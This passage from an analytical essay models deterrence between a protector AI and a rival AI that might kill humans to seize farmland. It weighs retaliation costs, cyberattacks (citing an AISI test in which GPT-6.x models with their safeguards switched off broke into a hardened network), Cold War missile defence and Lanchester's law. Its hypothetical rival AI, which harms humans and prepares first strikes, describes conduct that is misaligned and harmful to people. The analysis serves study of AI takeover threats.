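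The protector should likewise compare the resources needed to defend humans with what it would give up for them, not with what the rival needs to attack. Suppose it would give up as much as 1,000 plants' worth of resources. A shield that takes 500 is then worth building even if the rival can attack with one plant's worth, but a shield that takes 5,000 isn't, even if the rival has to use twice as much to attack it.

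Schelling argued that an enemy's losses are a reliable guide to one's own gains only in a zero-sum contest, where the two are equal. The protector and the rival are not in such a contest, since both would lose by fighting. But a threat can still help by drawing an enemy's resources away from other uses. At the height of the Second World War bombing campaign, up to a third of German military production went into air defence. If the rival similarly diverted machines to guard its power plants, it would have fewer to send against humans.

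However, the rival has little reason to guard its power plants just to escape the protector's threat. It gives up G by leaving humans alone, which is one plant in the example before the rival grows, so it should not use more than one plant's worth of resources to escape the threat. Defending a million plants would not be worth it. But the rival may build defences and first-strike weapons because of the other AIs, and these would also work against the protector. How fast the protector's need for resources grows may therefore depend more on conflicts among its rivals than on anything the protector does for humans.

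### Hurting an AI that can rebuild

The model treats a destroyed power plant as a permanent loss, which overstates the harm the protector can threaten if the rival's industry is growing quickly. If that industry doubles every year, destroying half of it sets the rival back a year, and destroying a tenth sets it back about eight weeks. Destroying 100 plants out of a million sets it back little more than an hour.

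If the rival's main reason for killing humans is to avoid a month's delay, retaliation that sets it back only an hour won't deter it, even if that retaliation is certain. To delay the rival by a month, the protector would have to destroy about 5.6% of its industry. That is 56,000 plants when the rival has a million and 5.6 million when it has a hundred million, so the damage needed grows in proportion to the rival's industry. If the rival thinks retaliation is only 50% likely, the protector has to threaten a two-month delay, which means destroying about 11% of the rival's industry.

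The protector could avoid this by threatening something that growth doesn't replace. A rival delayed by a month loses well under a billionth of everything it could eventually own. Permanently taking a millionth of its future territory, perhaps by settling a few star systems before the rival does, would hurt it far more than blowing up a tenth of its present industry. But the protector would have to reach and hold that territory against a stronger rival, which might take more than a few hundred weapons.

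Some of the rival's property may be out of reach. Its software can survive in backups. A weapon cannot catch a probe that left a year earlier at close to the speed of light, and it may take decades to reach machines around another star. This doesn't matter for a small threat. If the rival has 100 million plants and 99% of them are out of reach, the protector can still choose its 100 targets from the remaining million. But in a race, the protector may need to destroy 10 million plants, and extra weapons won't help if it can reach only a million.

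The rival could also move its property away before attacking. If it moved only to avoid retaliation, the move would probably take more time and resources than the farmland is worth. But if it was leaving Earth anyway, the protector's threat would weaken every year. The rival would also have less use for land on Earth, although it might still want the farmland as a launch site for its last departures.

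The protector also has to know where the targets are. Tracking a few hundred power plants should take few resources however large the rival becomes. Watching for a first strike is harder, because the protector has to follow the forces of all four rivals, and that task grows as they do. The protector needs less warning if its weapons are hidden well enough to survive a surprise attack. To identify the culprit after an attack on humans, it needs still more sensors.

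### Cheap cyberattacks

Software could make retaliation much cheaper, because an attacker that finds one flaw can use it against many machines. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, which describes a test of how well AI can break into a protected network. The models had to gain control of the part of a simulated company network that held the company's research. The network had no deliberately planted way in.

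GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives medians of $168 and 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, and $429 and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra.

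The conditions favoured the attackers. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and no human or AI defenders responded to the intrusion. A setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. The network was small and had no cloud services, one important Windows protection was off, and the software lacked the latest security updates. An official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre called the result a significant step up but said it did not show that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team.

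Such abilities have been improving quickly. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, down from its estimate of eight months the previous November. By May, newer models had beaten that trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

If a break-in costs a few hundred dollars and disables a power plant, the damage per weapon, u, is enormous relative to the weapon's cost. But the rival can attack the protector's weapons just as cheaply. A missile destroys one site at a time, whereas a rival that exploits a flaw in shared control software could disable all 400 weapons at once. Building another 400 with the same software would not help. The protector would need several forces with independently designed controls. If a rival had a 10% chance of disabling each of two such forces,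 and those chances were independent, it would have a 1% chance of disabling both.

A cyberattack is also a poor basis for a lasting threat. The protector cannot show the rival the flaw it plans to use, because the rival would fix it. If it keeps the flaw secret, the rival may find it anyway during a routine update, and the protector's attacks may all stop working without it noticing. The National Cyber Security Centre already tells organisations to install security updates within hours. A protector could use cyberattacks as additional punishments that need few resources, but it would be safer to have physical weapons as well.

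AISI's test is little evidence of which side would win if both were powerful AIs, because the models attacked a network that people had designed and that had no active defenders. A superintelligent rival might rewrite all its software to remove its flaws, in which case physical weapons would again be the main means of retaliation.

### How the cost of defence grows

Defence has to work against every kind of attack. McNamara wanted to count the cost of defences against other weapons along with that of Nike-X, the planned American missile shield, because the Soviet Union could otherwise use bombers. Better air defences would cost another $1.5 billion to $2.4 billion, and more fallout shelters $800 million. The planned shield included long-range interceptors to cover the rest of the country as well as short-range ones around the cities, because the Soviet Union could have exploded warheads outside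 the cities' defences and let the wind carry the fallout in. Humans similarly need protection from poisoned water, crop disease and a darkened sky as well as from missiles.

An attacker can also respond to a defence by adding weapons. McNamara estimated that a heavy defence of 50 cities, with improved air defences and shelters, would cost at least $20 billion. This defence would cut American deaths in a Soviet first strike from 100 million to 10 million if the Soviet Union did not respond. But if the Soviet Union added 650 mobile missiles, at a ten-year cost of about $20 billion, deaths would rise to 75 million.

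A shield is much more effective when it guards weapons than when it guards people, because retaliation can still work after most of the weapons are destroyed, while a defence that loses most of the people has failed. In McNamara's worst case, a light Nike-X system with an investment cost of about $4 billion would raise the number of surviving Minuteman missiles in 1974 from 90 to 280. A protector with only a small shield might therefore save more lives by guarding its weapons with it, provided the rival believed the protector would use them.

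A shield can deter an attack it couldn't stop, by making the attacker lose more than it would gain. The comparisons above leave this out because they assume a shield must stop an attack completely. Under Lanchester's square law, a simple model of combat, a guard of 200 machines fighting 10,000 equally good attackers loses but destroys about two of them. If each machine is worth as much as a power plant, and the farmland is worth only one power plant, the rival loses more than it gains. The rival can also be almost certain of this loss, because a guard under attack has every reason to fight.

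A guard of 200 machines takes half the resources of 400 retaliatory weapons. To destroy two machines in an attacking force of a million, the guard would have to grow to 2,000, which is beyond the protector's limit. Even so, the guard would have grown only tenfold while the rival grew a hundredfold. If the farmland's value to the rival also rose a hundredfold, the guard would need 20,000 machines. The resources it needs would then have risen as fast as those for retaliation, although from a lower starting point. The guard's weakness is that nearly everyone dies if the rival attacks anyway.

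Shelters may reduce the losses at low cost, at least at first. McNamara's department estimated that $800 million would add 50 million useful shelter spaces and save another 3% to 4% of Americans in a nuclear war. Building special shelters for the people still unprotected would cost another $1 billion and save less than 1%. American shelters only had to protect people until the fallout faded. If a rival wanted to keep the land, people might have to stay underground permanently.

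Distance can also help by giving the defender time to move its forces. McNamara pointed out that short-range interceptors had to be placed around particular cities in advance, so the attacker could concentrate on any city it chose. About a dozen batteries of the long-range Spartan interceptor would give some protection to the whole country, and where their ranges overlapped, the defender could also choose where to concentrate. If a rival's machines needed months to reach scattered human settlements, one mobile force might guard several of them. It would help less against an attack that travels at the speed of light, such as a laser or a computer virus.
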